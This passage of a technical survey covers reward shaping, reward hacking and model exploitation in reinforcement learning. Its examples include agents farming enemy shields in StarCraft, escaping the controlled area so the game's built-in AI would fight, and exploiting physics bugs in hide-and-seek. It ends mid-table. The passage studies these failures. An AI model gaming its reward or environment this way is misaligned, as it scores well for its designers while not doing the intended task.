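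Discounting makes the problem worse. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program that learned the team combat game Dota 2, in which a match lasts about 20,000 steps. One of the discount factors used was 0.9993, so at the start of a match, a win 20,000 steps away counted for less than a millionth of its undiscounted value.

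The usual remedy is reward shaping, adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning. It turns a sparse reward, given only for rare and decisive outcomes, into a dense one, given at most steps for many events. *StarCraft II* (2017), which presented a training environment based on the strategy game, offered both kinds. The sparse reward was the final result (win, tie or loss), described as "the real reward that we care about". The dense one was the game's own running score, which rises as a player mines resources and falls as the player loses units or buildings. That score only partly tracks winning, and it is not zero-sum, so two players who leave each other alone to mine can both score well.

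Dharna and colleagues point out that intermediate rewards can make an otherwise intractable task learnable but replace the true objective with a proxy. Intermediate rewards can therefore fail in any of the ways a proxy can.

### Shaping that cancels out

One form of shaping avoids this problem. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives each state a number, such as a rough estimate of how promising it is. Each move from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

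$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Moving to a more promising state pays, and moving back costs. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes because the potential of each intermediate state is added on arrival and subtracted on departure with the same discount, leaving only the terms for the first and last states. Designers set Φ to zero in every state where an episode can end, so the last state's term is zero. If the task never ends, the factor $\gamma^T$ makes that term approach zero as T grows. Either way the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from that state by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

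The three-cell corridor shows the difference this makes. The agent earns 1 for reaching R, one step in five fails, and γ is 0.9. Let Φ be 0.5 in the middle cell M and 0 in L and R. Stepping from L to M then earns an extra 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and stepping back brings a penalty of 0.5. Discounted by one step, that penalty is also 0.45, so pacing back and forth adds nothing. Suppose the designer instead gives 0.45 for each step from L to M and no penalty for the return. Pacing forever is then worth about 1.92 from L, while walking straight to R is worth only 1.30, so the agent would never reach R.

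Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy of a single agent, provided the potential Φ is zero at final states. Otherwise, the agent collects an extra $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, which depends on when and where it finishes, and therefore on its policy.

### The same guarantee with several agents

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) extended the result to games. Each agent $i$ can have its own potential Φᵢ, and the shaped game still has the same Nash equilibria as the original.

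Because the shaping rewards telescope, they add the same constant to an agent's return whichever policy it follows. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, the agent therefore gains exactly as much from switching policies as it would have without shaping. So if no agent could gain by switching before shaping, none can afterwards. This holds even if the game isn't zero-sum and the agents have different potentials.

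Lu and colleagues also proved a converse, that an extra reward without this form may change the equilibria under some transition rule and reward function. Such a reward may still be harmless in a particular game, but the designer has no guarantee.

The theorem preserves the whole set of equilibria, and a game can have several. In the version of the two-shop game where a lone price-cutter earns 2.9, both shops earn 3 if they both hold their prices and 1 if they both cut, and a shop that holds while its rival cuts earns 0. Holding together and cutting together are both equilibria. If a shop expects its rival to hold with probability $q$, holding earns it $3q$ on average and cutting earns $2.9q + (1-q)$, so holding is better only if $q$ is above 10/11. While both shops are still experimenting, neither can be that sure of the other, and both tend to learn to cut. Garrido-Merchán lists this among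 the known failures of independent learners, which settle on the safer equilibrium when their choices are noisy, even though everyone would earn more in the other one.

Shaping can change the outcome of such a game. According to Lu and colleagues, Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for one common learning method, adding a potential has the same effect as changing the starting estimates of what each action is worth. Suppose the shops set prices every week, and Φ is high after a week in which both held. The extra rewards cancel over the whole run, but early on they favour holding, perhaps for long enough that each shop learns it is profitable. A potential that favoured low prices would have the opposite effect. Wang and Soatto cite work by Devlin and Kudenko showing that potential-based shaping can change which equilibrium the agents reach, which may improve or worsen their performance.

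### Farming shields in StarCraft

Researchers often shape rewards without using a potential. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced 14 small battles in which a team of agents, each controlling one unit, fights a squad run by the game's scripted AI. By default, the team earns 1 point for each point of damage it deals, 10 for each kill and 200 for winning. The benchmark scales these rewards so that a battle yields at most about 20. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the damage term is there because learning from wins and losses alone is prohibitively hard in most of these battles.

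The damage term also led agents to let enemy shields regrow so that they could shoot them down again. *Off-Policy Correction* describes how this developed during training in a battle between three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and five Zealots, which are much stronger at close range. The Stalkers have to shoot, run and shoot again. The agents soon won almost every time, but with further training on the same reward, their average return climbed quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable. It was the only one of the 14 battles that this algorithm did not master. Two older algorithms had won 91% and 87% of the time there in the benchmark's original tests, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the failure.

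Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five enemies has 100 points of health and 50 of shields, and that the discount factor γ is 0.99. Killing them all at once earns 1,000 points: 750 for damage, 50 for kills and 200 for the win. Suppose also that the agents can strip all the shields, worth 250 points, once every 20 steps. Doing so ten times earns about 1,190 after discounting, even if time then runs out and the battle counts as a defeat, so the agents earn more by never finishing.

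Potential-based shaping removes this profit by replacing the damage reward with γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the amount of health and shields currently missing from the enemy squad. Stripping the shields still earns 0.99 × 250 = 247.5 straight away, so the agents get quick feedback for hitting their targets. As the shields regrow, Φ falls and the agents lose what they gained. A full cycle starts and ends at Φ = 0, so its discounted total is zero however long it takes. Winning immediately is now worth more than the cycle, because it earns 250 (200 for the win and 50 for the kills).

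Φ must be zero when the battle ends, so the agents give back all their outstanding credit for damage in the final step. This happens after both victory and defeat, so it does not favour either outcome. Without this step, the scheme would still remove most of the reward for cycling, but it would reward the agents for narrow defeats. The kill bonuses as they stand are not potential-based either, but they are harder to exploit than damage rewards because a dead unit stays dead.

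Others have tried to prevent the problem by choosing the size of the rewards carefully. *Growing Action Spaces* (2019) used a StarCraft reward in which damage counts as a fraction of the enemy's starting health, kills count four times as much, and a win adds 8. This was meant to ensure that damage never earns more reward than winning. It does if each point of health counts only once, but damage to an enemy that keeps healing could earn more than a win unless the reward subtracts the health it regains.

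The conventional reward is still used. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested its method on the standard dense reward and on a "sparse" one that dropped the health term but kept 10 points per kill. In the original benchmark, the sparse option gives only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so results for "sparse" rewards in StarCraft aren't always comparable. Removing one exploit can expose another. Dharna and colleagues report that after a patch stopped the shield farming, agents learned to break the simulator.

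### Too much caution in a wargame

A designer may also add rewards to change how an agent plays, not just how fast it learns. Using MiniHedgemony, their reduced version of RAND's defence-planning wargame, Wang and Soatto tested whether making agents more averse to losses, or penalising them for actions, would produce distinct and repeatable strategic styles.

Wang and Soatto first trained each side for 150 million steps against a rule-based opponent. The sides then took turns learning against opponents drawn from a pool of frozen earlier versions, so that neither could tailor its play to the other's latest policy. To measure progress, they played every saved version of one side against every saved version of the other and calculated Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

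Under the game's own scoring, later versions consistently beat earlier ones over about 50 generations. The attacker's rating rose from below 300 to nearly 1600, and the defender's from around 1000 to nearly 2000. The attacker gained about 140 points per 100 million training steps and the defender about 77, with the defender's ratings much more scattered. Wang and Soatto suggest that defence is harder to learn because a defender has to prepare for several possible attacks.

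The added reward terms made training worse. One variant penalised bad outcomes more heavily, and the other penalised unnecessary or expensive actions. In both, the agents explored less and became passive, and many more games ran out of time. Sometimes the two sides settled into behaviour that protected both their scores. Neither variant improved steadily enough for Wang and Soatto to compare playing styles, which had been the purpose of the project.

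A small calculation suggests how loss aversion can produce this. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −2 and a timeout 0. An agent that wins a decisive fight with probability $p$ expects

$$p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2,$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above 2/3. Both sides can't have a chance that good, and in self-play they tend to be evenly matched. At even odds each expects −0.5 from fighting, so both prefer to let the clock run. With ordinary scores of 1 and −1, neither would have had this reason to avoid a fight. The loss penalty has turned a zero-sum game into a general-sum one in which doing nothing suits both players. A charge for actions has a similar effect, since two idle players both save money.

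Wang and Soatto's explanation is that Hedgemony's rules already reward caution, so the extra terms counted it twice. They also note that neither term was potential-based, so they had reason to expect the equilibrium to shift. The experiment doesn't show that every such term would fail. It was a student project, and its training was fragile even without shaping. In an earlier setup, training collapsed partway through until they limited how far each update could change the policy. Smaller penalties or steadier training might have produced the distinct styles they wanted.

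### Five rewards for one network

Bates and colleagues ran a larger comparison in network defence. They trained agents on five reward functions and judged them all on their ground-truth score, the number of machines the attacker holds at the worst moment of each step. In the main experiments, the simulated network was a line of between 2 and 50 machines. The attacker entered at a fixed point and attacked on 90% of steps, and its attacks always succeeded. The defender could scan the network, restore a machine or place a decoy. They trained 25 agents with each reward function for every network size and order of play, and each agent then played 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

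The table gives the average number of machines compromised per step across the network sizes, so lower is better.

| Reward at each step | Attacker moves first | Defender moves first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 if no machine is compromised | 0.90 | 0.27 | 6.91 |
| +1 if none is compromised, −1 if all are | 0.90 | 0.61 | 4.50 |
| −1 for each compromised machine | 4.13 | 2.98 | 11.75 |
| −1 for each compromised machine, plus charges for actions | 5.65 | 3.99 | 13.24 |
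| −1 only if all machines are compromised | 9.31 | 9.01 | 12.54 |

The two rewards given for a clean network did best in every column of the table. On the 50-machine network with the attacker moving first, all 25 runs with each of these rewards found the best possible policy, and no run with the other three rewards did.

The first column also shows that a fixed turn order can hide compromised machines from the reward. Agents trained on the first reward earned a perfect 100 points per episode even though the attacker held an average of 0.9 machines at some point in each step, because the agents restored each machine before the simulator calculated the reward. No defender could have done better under that order. Turn order also changed the strategy these agents learned. They restored a machine on every step when the attacker moved first, but placed decoys on more than 99% of steps when the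 defender moved first. In most defender-first runs on the largest network, the attacker never captured a machine. Every reward gave worse results when the order varied and the attacker sometimes moved twice in a row.

Bates and colleagues conclude that dense rewards can bias agents towards worse policies. A bad reward can also make the best policy harder to find without changing which policy is best, and their data suggest that the agents learned poorly even by the rewards they were trained on. When the attacker moves first, restoring a machine on every step leaves none compromised when the reward is calculated, so this policy earns the maximum of 0 under the third reward in the table. Agents trained on that reward averaged about −493 on it. The fourth reward subtracts 0.5 for each restore, so the same policy would earn −50 per episode, but agents trained on it averaged about −658.

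The simpler rewards also did better with a second algorithm, though the size of their advantage depended heavily on which algorithm was used. The figures above come from agents trained with PPO, a widely used method, on its default settings. With DQN, another standard method, the two penalty-based dense rewards gave scores of about 1.3 when the attacker moved first, much closer to the optimum of 0.9 than with PPO. In random order they remained far behind, at 8 to 9 machines compared with fewer than 1.5 for the best two rewards.

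The advantage of rewarding a clean network also shrank on a more realistic network. Bates and colleagues repeated the test in a faster, corrected version of a CAGE competition simulator, with 13 machines divided into three zones. The clean-network reward led to an average of 1.29 compromised machines, against 1.41 for the competition's standard reward. In the worst 5% of cases, it did worse than the standard reward, at 3.11 against 2.02. The attacker also disrupted the critical operational server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03 under the standard reward.

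Which agent is better depends on what the defender wants to protect. The standard reward deducts 10 points when the attacker disrupts that server, and its agents rarely let this happen. But they let the attacker gain high-level access to office servers about 22 times per episode, compared with 1.3 for the other agents. The standard reward also deducts 1 point for restoring any machine, the same penalty as for leaving an ordinary user's computer compromised for ten steps. This was meant to discourage restorations, but agents that faced the penalty made 86 of them, compared with 66 for agents that didn't. Most of the restorations by penalized agents were on office servers, while the other agents concentrated on user computers, where the attack begins.

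### Hand-set rewards in Dota 2

OpenAI Five is the strongest case for dense rewards. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy the main building in each other's base. The designers' objective was to win, but Berner and colleagues also rewarded many events that human players generally consider good. These are some of the entries in their table:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
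| Winning the match | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Hero dies | −1 | That hero |
| Going from no health to full health | 2 | That hero |
| Each unit of gold gained | 0.006 | That hero |
| Each unit of experience gained | 0.002 | That hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | That hero |

Killing an enemy carries a penalty of −0.6 because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, and without the penalty the agent would be rewarded twice for the same achievement. The agent loses reward when its hero loses health and gets it back when the hero recovers, so it gains nothing overall, unlike the StarCraft agents that earned points whenever a shield came down. Berner and colleagues modelled the table loosely on potential-based shaping, but they say its guarantees do not apply.

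They then made three adjustments. First, they subtracted the average reward of the opposing heroes from each hero's reward. Two teams that collect gold side by side then earn nothing from it, which removes the kind of mutual comfort that stalled MiniHedgemony. Second, they multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played, because heroes become much more powerful as a match goes on and late rewards would otherwise have outweighed early ones. After 40 minutes a barracks is worth about 0.8 instead of 6, while the win is still worth 5.

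The last adjustment, which they called team spirit, mixes each hero's reward with those of its teammates. If hero $i$ earns $\rho_i$ and the team average is $\bar\rho$, the hero receives

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho.$$

Suppose one hero earns a reward of 1 and the other four earn nothing. With the weight τ at 0.3, that hero receives 0.76 and each teammate receives 0.06. With τ at 1, all five receive 0.2. Sharing all rewards matches the objective, since the team wins or loses together, but it makes each hero's reward depend on four others' actions, which obscures the effect of the hero's own actions. The designers therefore started τ at 0.3, while the heroes were learning basic skills, and raised it to 1.0 during training.

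In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0, and it later won 99.4% of 7,257 public games. Berner and colleagues had written the reward table once, from their own knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes as new versions of Dota came out. They then put most of their effort into scale, training for ten months with batches of up to about three million steps. If the need for precise reward weights had been the main limit on performance, a table written this way should have kept the agent well below champion level. But the team already had other parts of the specification. It trained the agent in the real game, though with only 17 of the 117 heroes and without certain items, and it could check the proxy reward against the true objective by counting wins.

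They also ran a small experiment without the table. An agent rewarded only for the result reached a skill rating of 155, on a scale where random play is 0 and a hand-written program scores about 100. A gap of 8.3 points means the better player wins about 80% of the time, so this agent beat the program easily. It learned much more slowly than an agent with the full table and played less well in the opening, but it also had a horizon of an hour instead of three minutes, so the two agents differed in more than their rewards. The version that beat the champions had a rating of 254, and the experiment doesn't show whether the result alone would have been enough with ten months of training.

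### When a sparse reward is enough

Self-play makes the Dota result less surprising. Every completed match has a winner, however badly both teams play, so even untrained agents see wins and losses from the start. This is partly why AlphaZero could learn chess from results alone. In the StarCraft battles, however, an untrained agent faces a competent scripted opponent and loses almost every time. In NetHack, no entry in the 2021 competition ever achieved the game's real goal. Designers have a strong case for intermediate rewards in games like these, where agents rarely or never win.

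Bates and colleagues say that for a sparse reward to work, it has to match the goal and the agent has to encounter it often enough during training. Their most successful rewards were easy to encounter because every episode began with a clean or nearly clean network. They call these rewards sparse because each depends on one or two network states, but a good defender collects +1 at almost every step. The results are therefore weak evidence about rewards that arrive only at the end of a long campaign, and Bates and colleagues do not claim that sparse rewards are better everywhere.

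An agent must also keep receiving the reward signal as its play improves. The reward that subtracted a point only when every machine had been compromised came last or close to last in every test. As the defence gets better, that outcome becomes rare, and the agent has less to learn from. Penalising a hospital's defender only when the whole network goes down would have the same weakness, even though that is the outcome the hospital most wants to avoid.

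When success is too rare for an agent to learn from, designers can use a potential function to give earlier feedback without changing the best policy. They still have to choose a measure of progress, and a poor one can slow learning or lead multiple agents to a worse equilibrium. Enemy health is an obvious choice in StarCraft. In network defence, the defender sees only part of what is happening, and Bates and colleagues consider it an open question whether designers can construct a suitable potential function.

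## Errors in the simulated world

An agent can have the right reward and still learn a bad policy if the world it trains in differs from the real one. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes work at the US Army Research Laboratory to train an artificial commander in simulated battles. In early experiments, the agent sent armoured vehicles across impassable terrain because a flaw in the simulator let them through.

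An example with invented numbers shows why an agent would exploit an error in its simulator. Suppose a unit earns a reward of 1 for reaching a town and nothing for anything else, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The road over the bridge takes ten steps, so that route is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If the simulator treats a ravine as open ground, driving straight across it takes two steps and is worth 0.81, so the best policy in the simulator is to drive into the ravine. In reality the unit never arrives and earns 0. The designers wanted the unit to reach the town quickly, and the reward matches that goal, so the only error is in the map.

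This is model exploitation, in which an agent scores well in the environment model through behaviour that fails in the real one. The error can be much subtler than a missing ravine. In the corridor example, leaving out a one-in-five chance of a failed step changed the best policy.

### How a small error grows

For each state and action, every possible next state has a probability in the real environment and a probability in the model. The total variation distance between these two sets of probabilities is the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. Let the model error δ be the largest such distance over all states and actions. If the model's largest error is to give a step an 81% chance of success when the real chance is 80%, δ is 0.01.

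A standard result, the simulation lemma, limits how far such an error can distort the value of a policy. Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, state it as

$$\left|J(\pi, M) - J(\pi, \hat{M})\right| \le \frac{2\gamma\,\delta\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $M$ is the real environment, $\hat{M}$ is the model and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), appears squared. A single wrong step can spoil all the rewards that come after it, which are worth up to one horizon's total, and there is about one horizon's worth of steps at which to go wrong.

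With a model error of 1%, γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 198. But every policy earns between 0 and 100 under these settings, so no two returns can differ by more than 100, and the bound rules nothing out. The proof allows for rewards as low as −$R_{\max}$. If rewards can't be negative, the bound can be halved to 99, which is still almost the largest difference possible.

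Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the source of the remaining slack. The usual proof adds a fresh 1% error at every step, as though the whole of the simulated future were still on track to be spoiled. After 100 steps it has misplaced all the probability there is, and it goes on adding. Lobel and Parr instead follow the part of the future on which the model and reality still agree. At least 99% of that overlap survives each step, so after 100 steps at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, is left. When the reward function is exactly right, adding up the steps gives

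$$\left|J(\pi, M) - J(\pi, \hat{M})\right| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

For the same case, this bound is 100 − 1/(1 − 0.9801), or about 49.7. No smaller bound is possible, because a simple example reaches it. In reality, an agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. In the model, it has a 1% chance at each step of moving permanently to a state that gives no reward. The policy's value is 100 in reality and about 50.3 in the model. The error has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.99 × 0.99.

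The table shows both bounds for a model error of 1% and rewards between 0 and 1.

| Discount factor γ | Highest possible return | Bound in Rajeswaran and colleagues | Bound in Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 198 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 19,980 | 909 |

The newer bound also grows with roughly the square of the horizon at first, then levels off because it cannot exceed the highest possible return. By γ = 0.999, however, it allows the model's predicted return to be off by up to 91% of that maximum.

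These figures compare one policy's return in the model with its return in the real environment. A policy trained in the model can fall short of the truly best policy by up to twice as much, because the model may overestimate the trained policy's return and underestimate the best policy's. At γ = 0.99, this shortfall can reach 99.5 out of a possible 100, so a model that is 99% accurate at every step guarantees almost nothing about how well the trained policy will perform.

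Real cases are usually milder. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives a version of the lemma that averages the model's error over the states and actions the policy encounters in the real environment. Inaccuracies elsewhere do not affect this average. As Rajeswaran and colleagues point out, a model for teaching a car to drive does not need to be accurate about how the car tumbles in a crash.

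But training changes where the policy goes. In the ravine example, if the map was built from the journeys of crews who always used the bridge, the model could match every recorded journey and still be wrong about the ravine. An agent trained in it will then head for the ravine, because the model predicts the highest reward there. Rajeswaran and colleagues address this by adjusting the policy a little, running it in the real environment, correcting the model where the policy went, and repeating. This works for a robot hand, but nobody can repeatedly test a policy in a real war to correct the model.

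Jiang argues that models learned from data may owe their bad reputation for compounding errors less to accumulation than to errors in the individual steps. Many of these models predict a single next state and are trained to bring it as close as possible to the true one, often pixel by pixel. A predicted image can be very close to the real one and still show something impossible, in which case the model error, as the lemma defines it, is large from the start.

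MuZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess without being given the rules, learned a model that predicts only what matters for the reward. Jiang shows that one common way of training such models, on predictions of future rewards, can favour a false model when chance is involved. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent either to room A, where only going left gives a reward of 1, or to room C, where only going right does. An agent that checks which room it is in can always get the reward. A false model might instead have a single room where either action gives 0.5. Its average squared error in predicting rewards is 1/4, against 1/2 for the true model, whose simulated toss is wrong half the time. Training would therefore favour the false model, in which checking the room has no benefit. Chess, shogi and Go involve no chance, so the flaw would not have appeared there, but it could in battles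 and network attacks, which do.

### Why almost every imperfect model misranks some policies

Designers use a simulator to choose between policies, so it does no harm for every predicted score to be too high if the order is right. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* builds its definition on this. Let $T$ be the real transition rule and $\hat{T}$ the model's. The pair is exploitable if there are policies π and π′ such that

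$$J_{T}(\pi) > J_{T}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\hat{T}}(\pi') > J_{\hat{T}}(\pi).$$

This is Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackable rewards, applied to transition rules instead of rewards. In the ravine example, π takes the bridge and π′ takes the short cut.

A model can be quite inaccurate and still rank policies correctly. One of the paper's examples has three states and two actions, and each policy chooses between the actions with the same probabilities in every state. A model that gives 70% weight to the true probabilities and 30% to pure chance ranks all of these policies correctly.

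That luck no longer holds once the agent can freely vary its action probabilities from state to state. The paper's main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set (a policy and all slight variations of it). On such a set, any two transition rules are exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

The proof starts in the same way as the one for rewards. If the expected return rises fastest in different directions under the two transition rules, some small change to a policy raises the return in the model and lowers it in reality. It is harder to show that if the directions agree throughout a small region, the two rules rank all policies alike. For rewards, Skalse and colleagues could rely on the return being linear in the reward. The return isn't linear in the transition probabilities, because the probabilities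 of successive steps are multiplied together. The new proof instead relies on the return being a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's probabilities. If two functions of this kind agree in this way throughout a small region, they do so everywhere.

As with rewards, considering only good policies does not help. Nor does it help to consider only policies that are almost deterministic.

Model exploitation is a special case of reward hacking, in the sense that if errors in a model reverse the ranking of two policies, some faulty reward would reverse the same ranking in the real environment. The converse is false. Suppose the correct reward is 1 for pressing a left button, wherever the agent is, and a faulty reward gives 1 for pressing the right button instead. The faulty reward reverses the ranking of "always left" and "always right". No error in the transition rule could do that, because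 neither policy's score depends on where the agent ends up.

Skalse and colleagues showed that for a finite list of policies, some imperfect but safe reward always exists. The new paper shows that this guarantee does not extend to models. Its counterexample has three policies whose ranking is the same under every possible transition rule, so there is no safe model with a different ranking, but no unsafe one either. Designers who only choose from a short list of plans may face less risk from an imperfect simulator than designers who let an agent search freely.

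### The safe horizon

Many reversals are too small to matter. The paper therefore introduces a tolerance ε and counts a reversal only if reality prefers one policy by more than ε while the model prefers the other by more than ε. Add the two preferences together and the total exceeds 2ε. The same total equals the model's misjudgement of the first policy plus its misjudgement of the second, and Lobel and Parr's bound limits each of those. So if the bound is no more than ε, a reversal of that size cannot happen. Setting the bound equal to ε and solving for the effective horizon gives the longest one that rules out such reversals. The paper calls it the safe horizon, and it equals

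$$H = \frac{1+\varepsilon}{2} + \sqrt{\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}}$$

for rewards between 0 and 1. With a model error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1,

$$H = 1 + \sqrt{0 + 100} = 11.$$

An agent with an effective horizon of at most 11 steps (γ up to about 0.909) cannot encounter a reversal larger than the tolerance. Lobel and Parr's bound confirms this, since it equals 11 − 10 = 1 at a horizon of 11 steps.

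With a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. Looking about ten times as far ahead, to 101 steps, requires a model a hundred times as accurate, with an error of 0.0001. The StarCraft battles in which Goecks and colleagues trained one of their commanders averaged 625 steps. A horizon that long would require an error of no more than about one in 390,000. A tolerance of 1 is strict, though, when the highest possible return is 625.

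The result assumes finitely many states and actions, and an agent that sees the full state, which no network defender or military commander does. It also covers only a single agent facing a fixed transition rule. Adaptive opponents would change that rule during play, and errors about opponents need separate treatment. Because δ is the largest error anywhere in the model, a large error in one place is enough to ruin the guarantee. Treating a single ravine as open ground makes δ equal to 1 however accurate the rest of the map is, and the safe horizon at a tolerance of 1 falls to two steps.

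Beyond the safe horizon, a large reversal is possible but not certain. The formula is exact for the worst model with a given error, and a typical model may do much less damage. Using the formula requires knowing δ, which means comparing the model with reality. Designers who model an imaginary company network or a future war can't make that comparison, because the real system doesn't exist.

### What agents did with flawed simulators

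The theorems show that misranked policies exist, but they don't show that agents find them. The best evidence that agents do comes from researchers' anecdotes about their own experiments. Dharna and colleagues collected several of these. The anecdotes cover only cases that people noticed and thought worth telling, so they can't show how common the problem is.

In an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2020), two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable blocks, ramps and walls. The hiders scored for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them. The hiders had a head start, and the first version of the playground had no edges. The hiders learned to pick up a wall and run backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers, so the seekers could never win. The researchers then enclosed the playground and added a penalty for leaving it.

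For a while, the teams did what the researchers had hoped. The hiders blocked doorways with boxes and locked them in place, and the seekers used ramps to get over the walls. But the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves whether or not they were touching the ground, so the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it across the playground to the hiders' shelter. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at a particular angle so that it passed through the outer wall and could not be recovered.

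The reward was sound throughout, since the hiders really were out of sight and the seekers did reach them. Competition probably made the search for flaws more thorough, because each team had to counter whatever the other had just learned. Nobody planned to use these agents outside the playground, so the only harm the tricks did was to spoil the kind of play the researchers wanted to study. In a simulator for planning real operations, a strategy that relied on passing a ramp through a wall would be worthless.

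The training software for the StarCraft battles described earlier also had a flaw. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, recalled that the team first trained agents without any intermediate rewards. The rewards rose, and everyone thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI, which was fairly competent, then took over the units and did the fighting. The wins were real by the rules of the game, but the agents had learned nothing about combat. The team changed how the software handled the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take over.

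Learned models have flaws that nobody programmed. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained one neural network to compress images from the shooting game Doom and another to predict what would come next. Together they formed a playable imitation of the game, in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player. A small third network then learned to play entirely inside this imitation. It found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some runs, and it could also move to extinguish fireballs as they formed. Moving this way has no such effect in the real game, so the policy was useless there.

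Ha and Schmidhuber explained that the agent could see the predicting network's internal state, which is something like a human player having access to the game engine's memory instead of only the screen. This made it easier for the agent to steer the network into situations that the training data didn't cover. The network's predictions were wrong there, and some of the errors earned the agent high rewards.

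In all these cases the score was rising, so it did not reveal the problem. Goecks and colleagues report the same from their military simulations, where people often discovered such exploits only when they examined the agent's behaviour after training. They also note that an agent that searches for any advantage is a good tool for finding faults in a simulator, provided that somebody examines what it finds.

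### Realism against speed

More realistic simulators would contain fewer such flaws, but they would run more slowly, and reinforcement learning agents need a lot of practice. Goecks and colleagues found no combat simulator that met all their requirements: running faster than real time, running many copies at once, letting a program read the situation and give orders, varying its scenarios, and modelling terrain, weapons and communications realistically.

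Goecks and colleagues first adapted StarCraft II, a science-fiction game, to represent a brigade attack across a dry riverbed. Siege tanks stood in for armour and artillery, and a fast fictional vehicle for mechanised infantry. They took weapon ranges from public sources, but estimated how much damage each unit could deal and survive, aiming for a fight that would challenge both sides. This balancing suits a game but makes the simulation a doubtful model of battle, because real forces are not matched to challenge each other, and a trained policy depends on these numbers. The set-up produced 8 million steps a day on 35 processors, which they still found too slow because their agents needed over 40 million.

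They also adapted OpSim, a simulator that the US Army uses for planning. After 212,000 simulated battles in 44 hours, the trained commander lost an average of 0.4 units per battle, compared with about 4 for a commander that followed rules written by military experts. It achieved this by sending only its strongest armoured units into the fight and holding back everything vulnerable. Whether this tactic would work outside OpSim depends on how well the simulator represents what the units held back would contribute.

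Some simulators were not designed for training learning agents. *AI-Enabled Conflict Simulation*, part of the documentation for the agent-training software package Abmarl, describes an attempt to use JCATS, a detailed simulator of land, sea and air combat that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory maintains. JCATS had an interactive mode, which ran slowly so that people could keep up, and a fast mode, which followed a prepared script and could not accept new orders during a run. A learning agent needs both speed and the ability to react, so the researchers wrote an interface that combined them. They also had to divide the simulator's continuous time into steps of 50 simulated seconds. Dividing time this way can hide events from the agent, as happened when a network defender repaired break-ins within a single step.

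The agent's task was to guide one infantry unit through a maze of buildings and fences, knowing only its own position. Before training in JCATS, the researchers built a crude stand-in, a grid of 20 by 20 squares with barriers in roughly the right places. It produced data 300 times faster, and they used it to decide what the agent should observe and what should earn a reward:

| What the agent observes | Reward | Training time in the stand-in | Steps |
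|---|---|---|---|
| Its surroundings | Reaching the goal, with a penalty for invalid moves | 1 minute | 132,000 |
| Its position only | Reaching the goal, with a penalty for invalid moves | 30 minutes | 2.5 million |
| Its position only | Reaching the goal | 2 minutes | 300,000 |

Letting the agent observe its surroundings worked best but was difficult to arrange in JCATS. Dropping the penalty made up most of the difference, which fits the evidence that extra penalties can slow learning. The researchers used the third design in JCATS and ran 256 copies for ten days, generating 136 million steps. After an hour the agent was heading in roughly the right direction, and it later learned to get around individual obstacles.

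This seems a sound way to use the two models, because the crude one only helped choose a design and the agent still learned its final policy in the detailed one. But the scenario had no enemy, and in a battle, a crude model that leaves out how the other side reacts might favour the wrong observations or rewards.

In *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, a paper for a NATO meeting, Chance, Pender and colleagues describe a program that looks for ways an enemy ("Red") might defeat a commander's plan. Their employer, the consultancy Frazer-Nash, built the program for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. They compared two levels of realism by training Red agents in Command: Modern Operations, a detailed commercial wargame that several armed forces use, and in RET, a simpler simulator of their own.

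| | Command: Modern Operations | RET |
|---|---|---|
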